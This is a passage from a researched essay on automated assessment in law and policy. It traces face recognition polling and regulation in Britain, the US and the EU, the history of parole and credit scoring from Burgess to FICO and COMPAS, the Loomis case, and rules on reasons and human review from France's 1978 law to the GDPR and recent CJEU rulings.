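Consumer products have also moved back towards identifying other people. Google's Nest cameras can recognise familiar visitors, and three lawsuits, now combined into one, allege that they also store the faceprints of neighbours and children who walk past. Levine (2026), in *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*, found no settlement as of October. Another suit, described by Kimery (2026) in *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*, accuses Meta of extracting biometric data from Facebook and Instagram photographs to build face recognition for its smart glasses. These are allegations, but the scanning they describe differs from unlocking one's own phone because the person scanned is not the customer.

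### Police vans and shop cameras in Britain

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. British police and shops took it up at almost the same time. London's Metropolitan Police first tried it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, and South Wales Police used it at a football final in Cardiff in 2017. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the Welsh force had acted unlawfully, partly because its policies left officers too much choice over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policies and kept using the technology. The government's 2026 police reform proposals would increase the number of face recognition vans five-fold, according to Policing Insight's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*.

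The main supplier to shops is Facewatch, founded by a London wine-bar owner troubled by thieves. Its system alerts staff when someone on a list of suspected offenders walks in. Southern Co-op and the owner of Sports Direct adopted it, and Sainsbury's began a trial in two stores in September 2025. The ICO investigated Facewatch and in 2023 accepted that it had a legitimate purpose, after the company agreed to changes such as focusing on repeat and serious offenders.

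The dates are too close for people to have accepted one use because they had spent years getting used to the other. Theft, cheaper cameras and better software explain both. But data moved between them in both directions. Between 2016 and 2018, the developer of the King's Cross estate in London ran face recognition on its streets with images supplied by the police. Since 2023, a group of large retailers has helped pay for a police unit that checks pictures of shoplifters against the national police database.

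In a lecture in February 2020, Cressida Dick, who then led the Metropolitan Police, treated consumer habits as evidence of what people would tolerate from police face recognition. She said that in an age of Twitter, Instagram and Facebook, concern about passing a police camera that didn't store people's images seemed much smaller than the public's expectation of being kept safe from knives.

### What people tell pollsters

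Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even benign-looking uses of the technology start to normalise it, and that only a ban can stop this. If face locks on phones have this effect, approval of police use should have grown as phones with this feature spread.

Several organisations with different interests in the answer have polled the public on face recognition. The Pew Research Center, a US non-profit, asked about trust (Pew Research Center, 2019) and about effects on society (*Public more likely to see facial recognition use by police as good*). The Home Office, which wants more police vans equipped with face recognition, paid for *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). The ICO, which regulates the vans, commissioned a survey from the agency Revealing Reality. Morning Consult, which sells polling data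 by subscription, published *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025). Two psychologists, Kay Ritchie of the University of Lincoln and Katie Gray of the University of Reading, asked the public the same questions twice, six years apart.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2019, 4,272 US adults | Trust law enforcement to use it responsibly? | 56% do |
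| Pew Research Center | November 2021, US adults | Would widespread police use be good or bad for society? | 46% good, 27% bad, 27% unsure |
| Home Office | January 2025, 3,920 people in England and Wales | Support or oppose its use in policing? | 64% support, 11% oppose |
| ICO | February 2025, 3,216 people in the UK | How comfortable with its use by the police? | 63% comfortable, 18% uncomfortable |
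| Morning Consult | June 2019 and August 2025, about 2,000 US registered voters each | Support its use in general? | 42%, then 48% |
| University of Reading | 2020, 1,107 people in the UK; January 2026, 1,001 in England and Wales | Comfortable with police searching for people on watchlists? | 79%, then almost 80% |

These figures vary more with the wording of the question than with time. In the Home Office survey, 97% of respondents said it was at least sometimes acceptable for police to compare a crime-scene picture with their files, while only 31% of Pew's respondents accepted police scanning people as they walk down the street. A ministry seeking to expand police use and a campaigner opposing it can therefore both quote accurate figures.

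Surveys that repeat the same questions are the best evidence of change, and they give little support to the idea that face recognition on phones makes people more accepting of police use. Ritchie and Gray found that comfort with police watchlists stayed flat over six years in which face locks became standard on new phones. Support for using the technology in criminal investigations also barely changed, from 90% to 89%, as they report in Policing Insight. Trust in the police to use it responsibly fell from 63% to about 55%. Support at 90% has little room to rise, which may hide some movement, but that can't explain the loss of trust.

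The six-point rise that Morning Consult found is larger than sampling error would produce, and it was uneven across parties. Republicans were six points more likely than Democrats to support face recognition in 2019 and twelve points more likely in 2025. Members of both parties unlock their phones by face, so phones can't explain why the gap doubled, but a change in who ran the government and what it used the technology for might.

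The ICO's researchers compared their results with a 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Awareness that phones use face recognition rose from 55% in 2019 to 92% in 2025, while comfort with police use was 67% in 2019 and 63% in 2025. The researchers warn that the questions differed, as the 2019 question was about CCTV footage in investigations. Even so, exposure increased greatly with no visible increase in approval, which doesn't fit the normalisation account well.

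Anyone who argues that precedents spread upward, from ordinary uses to high-stakes ones, also has to explain why many people trust the state with face recognition more than they trust companies. In the ICO survey, 71% were comfortable with it at border control, the same share as for unlocking a phone. Pew found in 2019 that 36% trusted technology companies to use it responsibly and 18% trusted advertisers, both well below the share who trusted the police. The University of Lincoln's *Public Attitudes Towards the Use of Automatic Face Recognition Technology* (2022), based on work with the University of New South Wales, found that people trusted the police most, then governments, then private companies. Among voters polled by Morning Consult, majorities approved of its use by airport security, by the police and on phones, but only 37% approved of its use by social media companies.

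In the Home Office survey, support for police use ran from 81% among people who trusted the police completely to 30% among those who didn't trust them at all. Phone habits are unlikely to make as large a difference. A defender of the upward claim could coherently answer that phones make the scan itself seem harmless and that people then decide separately whom to trust with it, but trust would still matter more than phones. The polls don't support the downward claim any better. People have accepted face checks at airports for years but are less willing to accept face recognition by social media companies.

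People do not simply prefer the state as operator, since Pew found that 53% favoured shops using face recognition to confirm an account holder's identity at checkout, while 31% accepted police scans on the street. Respondents seem to have cared about the task (verification at checkout, identification on the street) and the place as well as the operator, much as Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity predicts. In the two British surveys, the least popular of the police uses compared was the one most like using a phone, in which an officer photographs a person with a mobile device and checks the face against a database. Of the ICO's respondents, 61% were comfortable with it, and many worried about leaving so much to an individual officer.

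Familiarity doesn't reliably produce approval either. In Pew's 2021 survey, people who had heard a lot about police use were more likely to call it a bad idea. Among those aged 50 and over, 52% thought widespread police use a good idea, against 40% of younger adults, although younger adults are presumably at least as used to scanning their own faces. Mesch and Lam (2025), in *Public perceptions about the police's use of facial recognition technologies*, analysed 5,307 people's answers to a Pew survey and found that familiarity and privacy concerns were critical to explaining both the benefits and the harms people expected.

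These correlations can't show whether phones changed anyone's mind. Someone who likes new technology may buy a phone with Face ID and welcome police cameras for the same reason. Younger people may be more sceptical because of their politics, and might be even more sceptical without the phones. Some participants in the ICO's focus groups linked their comfort with biometrics to unlocking phones and online banking, but that was comfort with verification. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they began using a face lock, and none of these pollsters did. Phones could have had a small effect on attitudes, but a large one would be hard to reconcile with the flat British figures.

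### Whom the laws bind

Laws, like attitudes, differ by setting. In May 2019 San Francisco passed an ordinance that made it the first big American city to forbid its own departments, including the police, to use face recognition. The ban doesn't cover shops, landlords or phone makers, and the city has no power over federal agents, who can use Mobile Fortify on its streets. The ordinance also barred departments from obtaining face recognition, which made the iPhones that many city employees carried unlawful purchases. In December 2019 the city's supervisors kept the ban on use but amended the ordinance so that departments could buy such devices when they were needed for other reasons, provided that staff left the feature off.

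San Francisco police also got around the ban by asking outside agencies to run searches for them, at least five times according to a May 2024 report in the *Washington Post*. That March, voters had approved a measure that let the police try out new surveillance tools before the city had approved a policy for them. Boston and Oakland followed San Francisco with similar bans, and Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 by also barring private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public. New Orleans restricted police use in 2020 and Virginia did so in 2021, but both loosened their rules in 2022.

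The European Union's AI Act regulates face recognition according to the task. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live remote identification in public places, except to find victims and missing people, prevent a specific and imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use needs a national law that permits it and prior approval from a court or independent authority, though in an emergency police may start first and apply within 24 hours. These limits do not apply to verification, such as unlocking a phone. The Act also bars both companies and governments from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from CCTV footage or, as Clearview does, from the internet.

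The ban on live identification doesn't cover shops, which fall under general data protection law. That law can be strict. Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021 for scanning every customer to find people whom courts had barred from its stores. Britain left the EU before the AI Act and has no equivalent restrictions on police. Britons and their European neighbours use much the same phones, but their governments have gone in nearly opposite directions on live police scanning. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it is close to the check of finding a place that refused, and it suggests that consumer habits leave lawmakers a wide choice.

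Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 restricts companies but exempts state and local government, the reverse of San Francisco's approach. It followed the collapse of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, which left customers wondering who would buy their prints. The Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint or face scan, and it lets individuals sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. An amendment in August 2024 kept the consent rule but sharply cut potential damages by limiting each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric in the same way. Google doesn't offer face recognition on its Nest cameras in Illinois.

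The Act was written to protect shoppers and exempted the police, but it still ended up restricting a high-stakes use, face recognition by police in Illinois. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview, a supplier to the police, under the Act. In a settlement in May 2022, the company agreed to stop giving most private businesses in the United States access to its database. It also agreed not to sell access to any state or local agency in Illinois, including the police, until 2027.

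## Risk scores for parole, credit and sentencing

Illinois was the first state to use a statistical score when deciding which prisoners to release. From 1917 most offenders there received a range of years instead of a fixed term, and parole officials chose the release date. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) reports that in the mid-1920s one supervisor and three assistants were responsible for more than 7,000 prisoners. They never reached some cases and spent two or three minutes on others. Lawyers and politicians often lobbied them on prisoners' behalf.

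### Burgess's parole tables

The chairman of the parole board asked a group of Illinois academics to study the system, and they reported in 1928. One of them, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, took the records of 3,000 men paroled from three prisons and compared those who had broken parole with those who had kept it. The 22 factors he looked at included the offence, the number of accomplices, the man's age, marital status, neighbourhood, work record, previous convictions and punishments in prison, his father's nationality, and a psychiatrist's forecast. Another factor was "social type", with categories such as hobo, gangster, farm boy and ne'er-do-well.

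Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, explains how Burgess turned 21 of these factors into a score. A man earned one point for each factor on which he belonged to a group that broke parole less often than the average for his prison. At Joliet prison the average was 28.4%. Men with a regular work record had a violation rate of 12.2% and men with an irregular one 24.3%, so both groups earned a point. Men who had done only casual work (30.3%) or none (44.4%) earned nothing. Burgess then added up each man's points and worked out how many men at each level had broken parole. These are the results for 1,000 men from Joliet:

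| Points | Men paroled | Broke parole (approximate number) | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0% |

The spread is impressive, but Burgess measured it on the same men whose records had determined the points, which makes any method look more accurate than it would be on new cases. In his own study of 1,192 Minnesota parolees, Vold separated the men into an operating group and a control group. He also objected that Burgess counted every factor equally and that one man could be a hobo, a drunkard and a gangster at once. Violation rates within a category also differed between prisons. Hobos broke parole at a rate of 14.3% at Pontiac and 70.5% at Joliet, and drug addicts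 at 4.3% and 83.3%.

Illinois began using the tables in 1933 and hired a "Sociologist and Actuary" to prepare a forecast for each prisoner. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, told prison officials that the forecasts failed if a board used them "too mechanically", and that members also weighed a psychiatrist's report, job arrangements and a hearing with the prisoner. He reported that violations were 24.4% below the forecast at one prison and 40% below it at another, or 18.8% at the second after he allowed for the board's choice of better risks. He partly credited better supervision, and crime in Chicago was also falling, so the figures don't measure how much the tables helped.

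### Fair Isaac's scorecards

Lenders had long judged borrowers by character. The historian Josh Lauer, author of *Creditworthy* (2017), told Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* that credit managers tried to infer whether an applicant seemed organised, mature and responsible. Fair, Isaac and Company did the most to replace this judgment with arithmetic. The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded it in California in 1956. Both worked in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan military and industrial operations.

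*Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) reports that Fair Isaac began by writing to 50 of the largest consumer lenders. Only one, a finance company called American Investment, replied, and by 1958 it had the first commercial scorecards. These were physical cards. A clerk asked the applicant each question, wrote down the points for the answer and added them up at the end. To set the points, Fair Isaac's analysts travelled to loan offices and photographed old files with microfilm cameras. Housewives, paid a few cents a file, then coded the contents for a computer.

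Each scorecard worked only for the lender whose files were used to build it. Lenders also defined "bad" differently. One might count a single missed payment, and another three months without paying, so the same person could be a good risk to one lender and a poor risk to another.

The general FICO score, which lenders first received in 1989, removed that dependence by using records from credit bureaus, which collect repayment histories from many lenders. By 1991 Fair Isaac had a model running at each of the three national bureaus, scaled so that the same score meant the same risk at all three. Poon argues that this made risk look like a property of the person, when it had previously described one lender's past customers.

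### How the points become a score

A credit score restates odds. If 30 borrowers repay for every one who defaults, the odds of repayment are 30 to 1. A typical scale uses the formula

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a lender wants 600 points to mean odds of 30 to 1, and wants every 20 points to double the odds. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the logarithm, so the factor must be 20 ÷ 0.693 = 28.85. The offset is then 600 − 28.85 × ln 30, which comes to 501.9. A borrower whose odds are 60 to 1 gets 501.9 + 28.85 × ln 60 = 620. About 1 in 31 borrowers at 600 will default, and about 1 in 61 at 620. The FICO scale, which runs from 300 to 850, has its own constants.

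Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, a shop clerk could work out a credit score by adding points. Montgomery Ward, a large American retailer, gave Congress an illustration in the 1970s. In it, home owners hold 90% of good accounts but only 20% of bad ones. Owning a home therefore multiplies the odds of being a good account by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, which adds 28.85 × ln 4.5, or 43 points. Not owning one multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 1/8, which subtracts 60 points. From a starting score of 600, the owner ends with 643 and the non-owner with 540. If men hold 60% of both good and bad accounts, the ratio is 1 and being a man adds no points. Real scorecards also adjust for overlap, because home owners tend to have lived at one address for longer and a lender shouldn't count the same fact twice.

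Burgess's method was cruder because every factor counted for one point, but its result has the same form. On the scale above, his best band at Joliet would score about 623 and his worst about 469.

*Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, by Rona-Tas, points out that a lender never sees how the people it refused would have behaved, so it learns only from those it accepted. Parole boards have the same problem with prisoners they don't release. According to Rona-Tas, credit scoring models sort 60 to 80% of borrowers correctly, and there is surprisingly little direct evidence that the models beat loan officers.

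### Did either borrow from the other?

Burgess published 30 years before Fair Isaac sold its first scorecard, but some lenders built their own scoring systems before Fair Isaac did. Kiviat (2019), drawing on Lauer, dates the first ones to the 1930s, when the Chicago mail-order firm Spiegel and some banks and finance companies gave applicants points for occupation, marital status, race, income and neighbourhood. Burgess worked in the same city and used several of the same traits, which hints at a link, but there is no sign that Spiegel's managers read parole research. A retailer with thousands of unpaid accounts also had its own reason to look for patterns in them. According to Poon, Fair and Isaac took their approach from military planning.

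Insurance is the better candidate for a shared source. Burgess wrote in 1928 that his rates should be as useful to a parole board as "similar rates have proved to be in insurance". Illinois gave the forecasting job to an actuary, the insurance industry's word for someone who calculates risks. In lending, the comparison with insurance appears most clearly as a defence of an existing practice. Poon (2012), in *What Lenders See*, quotes a federal commission that in 1972 called statistical discrimination in consumer credit "as acceptable" as it was in underwriting insurance. Insurance gave both fields a precedent, but each seems to have developed its arithmetic separately.

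Fair Isaac later tried to apply its method in other fields. In an interview that Rona-Tas quotes, a former salesperson recalled projects to help the tax authorities choose whom to audit and to help the cosmetics firm Avon choose its saleswomen. A project to help universities pick students failed because nobody could define what counted as a good result. The tax work is an example of upward spread, but only of a technique, since the government already had the power to audit.

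Parole scoring stayed mostly within Illinois for a generation. By 1961 only one other state used statistical prediction in its parole decisions. In the 1970s the federal parole authorities adopted the Salient Factor Score, which had seven items, most of them about past offences. Its designers chose Burgess's one-point method because field staff could calculate it easily. The federal authorities demonstrably copied an earlier user, but both were deciding when to release prisoners.

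### How borrowers won a right to reasons

In the early 1970s American lenders openly refused credit to whole categories of people. Poon's dissertation quotes a letter telling an applicant that the card issuer could not give cards to anyone over 65. Some lenders also scored applicants by race. A federal official testified that one system might give a white applicant seven points and an applicant of Spanish origin four. At Household Finance, where a manager was sure that Black borrowers repaid less reliably, Fair Isaac built one scorecard with race and one without, and the results were identical.

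Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds, and gave applicants the right to specific reasons for a refusal. From then on, a lender could not legally have used the father's nationality, one of Burgess's factors, in a loan decision.

Some sponsors of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act distrusted scoring. Leonor Sullivan, who chaired the House subcommittee, said in 1974 that lenders must not treat applicants as "statistics of loss experience among a class of debtors". Montgomery Ward, which had 26 scorecards, answered that its system combined about 12 factors and that no single factor could cause a refusal. The retailer's side largely won, as Regulation B, which implements the Act, permits statistically sound scoring systems. These may even use age as long as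 they don't count old age against an applicant.

Scoring then spread quickly. One reason, according to Rona-Tas, is that a formula helped protect banks against discrimination suits. A safeguard that regulated scoring had made it more acceptable.

Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the principal reasons, but not to publish its scoring formula. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary describes one way to find the reasons, which is to average the points that applicants who only just passed got on each factor and see where the refused applicant fell furthest below. If those applicants averaged 10 points for housing and 5 for time in their job, and the refused applicant got −60 and −10, the notice lists housing first, with a gap of 70 points, and time in the job second, with a gap of 15.

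### Credit records in insurance, renting and hiring

Industries other than lending were using credit records before the FICO score existed. Retail Credit, the Atlanta company that became the credit bureau Equifax, spent much of the twentieth century selling reports on individuals to insurers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 listed insurance and employment, alongside lending, among the permitted uses of a consumer report. Later users of credit data therefore did not need to cite banks' use of it as a precedent.

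Car insurers began pricing policies with credit-based scores in the 1990s. The Federal Trade Commission concluded in 2007 that the scores predicted claims. It also found that Black and Hispanic drivers were over-represented among the lowest scores, and that a small part of the scores' predictive power came from acting as a proxy for race. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't allow insurers to use these scores to price car insurance.

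Landlords use credit records directly and through tenant-screening companies. In 2024 one of these companies, SafeRent, agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle a suit by Massachusetts renters. The renters alleged that its score counted credit history but ignored the housing vouchers that guaranteed much of their rent. SafeRent also agreed to stop scoring applicants who use vouchers unless an outside body validated the score.

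Employers get a version of the credit report without the score. Washington State restricted employers' use of these reports in 2007, and about a dozen states have followed, including New York from April 2026. The economists Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson found that such bans lowered the rate at which Black job-seekers got jobs, perhaps because employers relied on less precise information instead.

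Permission to use credit data spread to renting, insurance and hiring more easily than the lender's duty to give reasons. A landlord or insurer who turns someone down because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it, disclose any score used and tell the person how to dispute errors. An employer must provide a copy of the report before acting on it. But none of them has to explain the decision itself as a lender must.

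### From parole tables to COMPAS

Many states turned against parole in the 1970s and wrote sentencing guidelines instead, and Illinois abolished parole release, but prediction remained in use. Harcourt shows that parole prediction tools narrowed over the century until they relied mainly on criminal history, and that the new guidelines kept that focus. His later book *Against Prediction* (2007) argues that the tools also changed people's idea of just punishment. As forecasting improved, locking up those most likely to offend came to seem like the natural purpose of prison. If he is right, the tools helped change the standard by which people judged them.

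Some of Burgess's social factors returned with COMPAS, which Northpointe developed in the late 1990s for prison and probation agencies. Some of the 137 items on its questionnaire ask whether a person's parents went to jail or whether friends have been arrested. COMPAS ranks people from 1 to 10 against a comparison group, so a score of 8 means that a person ranked as higher risk than about 70% of that group, but it doesn't give a probability. Labels such as "high risk" are even vaguer. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* notes that "high risk" could correspond to a 45% chance of arrest within a year, which would mean that most people with the label would not be arrested in that time.

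Corrections agencies used COMPAS to plan supervision and treatment. It spread to another high-stakes use when Wisconsin included the scores in the reports that judges read before sentencing, and the scores began to influence how long offenders would be in custody.

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Northpointe's COMPAS software rated him high on all three of its risk scales, and the judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't challenge their accuracy.

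The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But the court ruled that a judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. The presentence report must warn judges that the method is secret, that studies have raised questions about its treatment of minorities, and that Northpointe did not design the tool for sentencing. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, complained that the court had not understood how COMPAS worked. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

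Two months before the Wisconsin ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that a given rating meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with those ratings were arrested again. Both sets of figures were right, and researchers soon proved that when two groups have different rates of re-arrest, an imperfect score generally can't equalise both measures at once.

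### What the borrower learns and Loomis did not

Like Loomis, borrowers do not know everything about how their scores are calculated, because FICO's weights are also a trade secret.

| | Refused borrower | Eric Loomis |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind the score | Can get the credit report and dispute errors | Could check his answers and criminal record |
| Main factors that lowered or raised the score | Yes | No |
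| Weights in the formula | No | No |
| Reasons for the final decision | Yes, in the lender's notice | Yes, from the judge |

Nobody told Loomis which facts had raised his score the most. Northpointe could have done so without revealing its weights. It had published the general form of its violence scale, which combines current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking rules, and work and education. The method lenders use to find their reasons would work just as well on those five inputs. Trade secrecy therefore explains why Loomis didn't get the formula he asked for, but not why nobody gave him reasons.

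Part of the answer is that the two people could invoke different kinds of law. The borrower has a statute that Congress wrote for lenders, while Loomis had only the constitutional guarantee of due process, which his lawyers argued from earlier sentencing cases. One was *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had relied on confidential information that the defence never saw. A court can extend a rule from statutes by analogy, as the Supreme Court did for the dock worker's widow in *Moragne*, but the Wisconsin court decided Loomis's case within sentencing law.

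Credit applicants also had more political strength than convicted offenders. Poon suggests that women won protection first because their groups were better organised to present evidence. Associations of retired people sent Congress letters from members such as a Mr Brown of New Jersey, who was refused a card despite having $50,000 in securities and almost no debt. Convicted offenders had no comparable lobby and far less public sympathy. Lenders also had a reason to accept the rule, because a scoring system that Congress had examined was easier to defend. Northpointe gained nothing comparable from explaining its scores to defendants.

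The court's view of the judge's role probably mattered as well. Lenders often let a score settle a case, so explaining the score also explains the decision. At sentencing, a judge decides and states reasons in open court, and the Wisconsin justices relied on this to make up for Loomis being unable to see how his score was calculated. This is only a partial remedy, because a judge who doesn't know what produced a score can't tell whether it counts a prior conviction the judge has already considered. Laws on human review address whether a human in the loop is an adequate safeguard, and the EU's Court of Justice applied them to a credit score itself in its 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

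Other courts and legislatures have given defendants more access to risk assessments. In 2017 the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a man on probation was entitled to see his complete assessment, including the questions and the scoring. A 2019 Idaho law on pretrial risk tools goes beyond any right borrowers have, opening the data and records behind the tools to public inspection and barring their makers from claiming trade secrecy. There is no sign that the Kansas court or the Idaho legislature borrowed from lending law. Defendants and their advocates could draw on the older principle that the accused may see the evidence.

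### The rules in late 2026

Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now administers Regulation B, told them that this duty applies however complex their models are. In 2023 it added that a lender can't pick the nearest reason from the sample form if the true reason is something else. The Bureau can withdraw this guidance, but the duty itself is in the statute and the regulation.

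Since the 1970s regulators had applied an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law with a neutral rule if it shut out far more of one group than another without a good business reason. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed removing the test, and its final rule, published in April 2026, removes it from July. A refused applicant still learns why a model turned them down, but has a weaker claim under this Act if the same model turns down most people like them.

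States have taken up the idea of requiring reasons for other consumer decisions. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies using AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, insurance and loans to disclose the "principal reason or reasons" for an adverse decision. This wording closely follows Regulation B, which is good evidence that it was copied. The legislature delayed the Act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law still entitles people to notice of automated decisions and an explanation after an adverse one.

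In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules for businesses that use automated systems to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. From January 2027, businesses must let people ask how the system reached its result and, in many cases, opt out. An earlier draft also covered insurance and criminal justice, but the regulator removed both. The rules don't apply to courts, so they give a defendant in California no right to learn what raised a risk score.

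## The rule that a human must decide

The Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consult Eric Loomis's secret risk score largely because the judge, not the software, chose the sentence. Many laws on automation likewise let a machine advise but require a person to decide. The rule has two separate origins. French legislators wrote it into a data protection law in 1978, and campaigners against autonomous weapons proposed a version called "meaningful human control" in 2013.

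### One French article, two rules

In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a French government plan to link the state's files on each citizen through a single identity number. The outcry led to a commission of inquiry and then to the law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and freedoms. Bygrave (2000) quotes Article 2 of the law in English in *Minding the machine*.

The article's first sentence bars courts from basing any decision that appraises human conduct on an automatic profile of the person. The second bars administrative and private decisions of that kind only if such a profile is their *sole* basis. In the French, that one word is the main difference between the two rules. A bank could therefore use a computer profile as long as someone also weighed other evidence, while a judge could not rely on one at all. Wisconsin's later rule for COMPAS, which lets judges consider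 the score in sentencing but not treat it as decisive, falls between the two.

Parliament passed the rule for courts and the milder rule for banks and officials on the same day, in the same article, so neither was a precedent for the other. It is better to read Article 2 as one rule that grows stricter as the stakes rise. The legislators may have thought of judges first, since judges come first in the text, but the sentence on banks and officials doesn't refer back to the one on courts.

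The next stage is clearer, because only the milder half of the French rule spread beyond France. The European Commission's first draft of a data protection directive, in 1990, gave people a right not to face an "administrative or private decision" based solely on an automatic profile. The 1992 draft kept that phrase and, like the first, had no stricter rule for judges. This is probably because the European Community had little power over criminal justice at the time, and the final Directive of 1995 left criminal law out of its scope. France still forbids its judges to base a decision on an automatic evaluation of someone's personality.

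### From offices to the police

Article 15 of the 1995 Directive dropped the words "administrative or private" and referred only to a decision. Bygrave explains that the right applied only if four conditions were all met: there was a decision about a person, it had legal effects or affected the person significantly, it rested solely on automated processing, and the data served to evaluate something like the person's creditworthiness or conduct. Bygrave compares the right to a house of cards because it no longer applied if any one condition failed.

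The word "solely" was the easiest to get around, because a company could add a clerk to sign whatever the computer produced. Bygrave argued that a decision is still automated if nobody actively assesses the result before it becomes final.

The Commission gave two reasons for the rule. It thought people should be able to take part in decisions about themselves, which they can't do if an institution looks only at their "data shadow". It also feared that a computer's output would seem so objective that officials would give it too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility. In 1992 it suggested that a lender could comply by letting a computer approve loans and, when the score was negative, delaying the answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

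Both reasons apply to the police as much as to lenders. In 2008 the EU adopted common rules for data that police forces exchange, including a provision on automated decisions that repeats the Directive's wording about evaluating "certain personal aspects" of a person. A 2016 directive extended the rule to police and criminal justice data in general. The safeguard spread upward, from offices and banks to policing, and the repeated wording is good evidence of copying. The police version was weaker than the one France had written for its judges, because police may act on a fully automated decision if a law authorises it and gives the person at least the right to human intervention.

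The rule had less success abroad. Bygrave notes that the "safe harbor" agreement of 2000, which set terms for sending personal data from the EU to American companies, left the rule out. American lenders have to give reasons for a refusal, but they have never had to put a person in charge of the decision.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, keeps the rule in Article 22. It allows fully automated decisions when a contract requires them, when a law authorises them or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Europe's data protection authorities said in guidance that a token check doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly found that review by Uber's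 staff was little more than symbolic in the case of drivers the company had dismissed after its software flagged them for fraud.

### When a score is already a decision

A harder question arises when one company computes a score and another acts on it. A German lender refused credit to a person called OQ in court papers after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. OQ asked SCHUFA to erase the data and explain how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method, but it treated the weights as a trade secret and said that the lender had made the decision. On that argument, nobody owed OQ an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA hadn't made the decision.

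On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that both the credit bureau and the lender therefore have to comply with the article. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court sent the case back to the local court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed such scoring.

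Under the ruling, a company can no longer satisfy the safeguard by pointing to an employee who formally approved the result. Someone has to find out how much the employee relied on the score, and the best evidence is how often employees depart from it. If a bank refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, its loan officers have little influence over those decisions.

Regulators quickly applied the ruling beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner issued an opinion on AI the day of the ruling, reasoning that AI systems, like credit bureaus, often prepare decisions that others make. The same reasoning would also apply to a risk score that a judge almost always follows. But the GDPR doesn't govern criminal courts, so a European defendant would need a court to extend the ruling by analogy.

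The Court decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. Legal scholars had argued in 2017 that the GDPR gave people only limited general information about automated decisions. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the company had used her data to reach its result, and that sending her the formula would not be enough. The company could, for example, tell her how far the outcome would have changed with different data. If it claimed trade secrecy, it had to show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

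A customer in Vienna who was refused a cheap phone contract therefore has a better claim to an explanation of her score than Loomis had when he faced prison.

### Europe relaxes the rule

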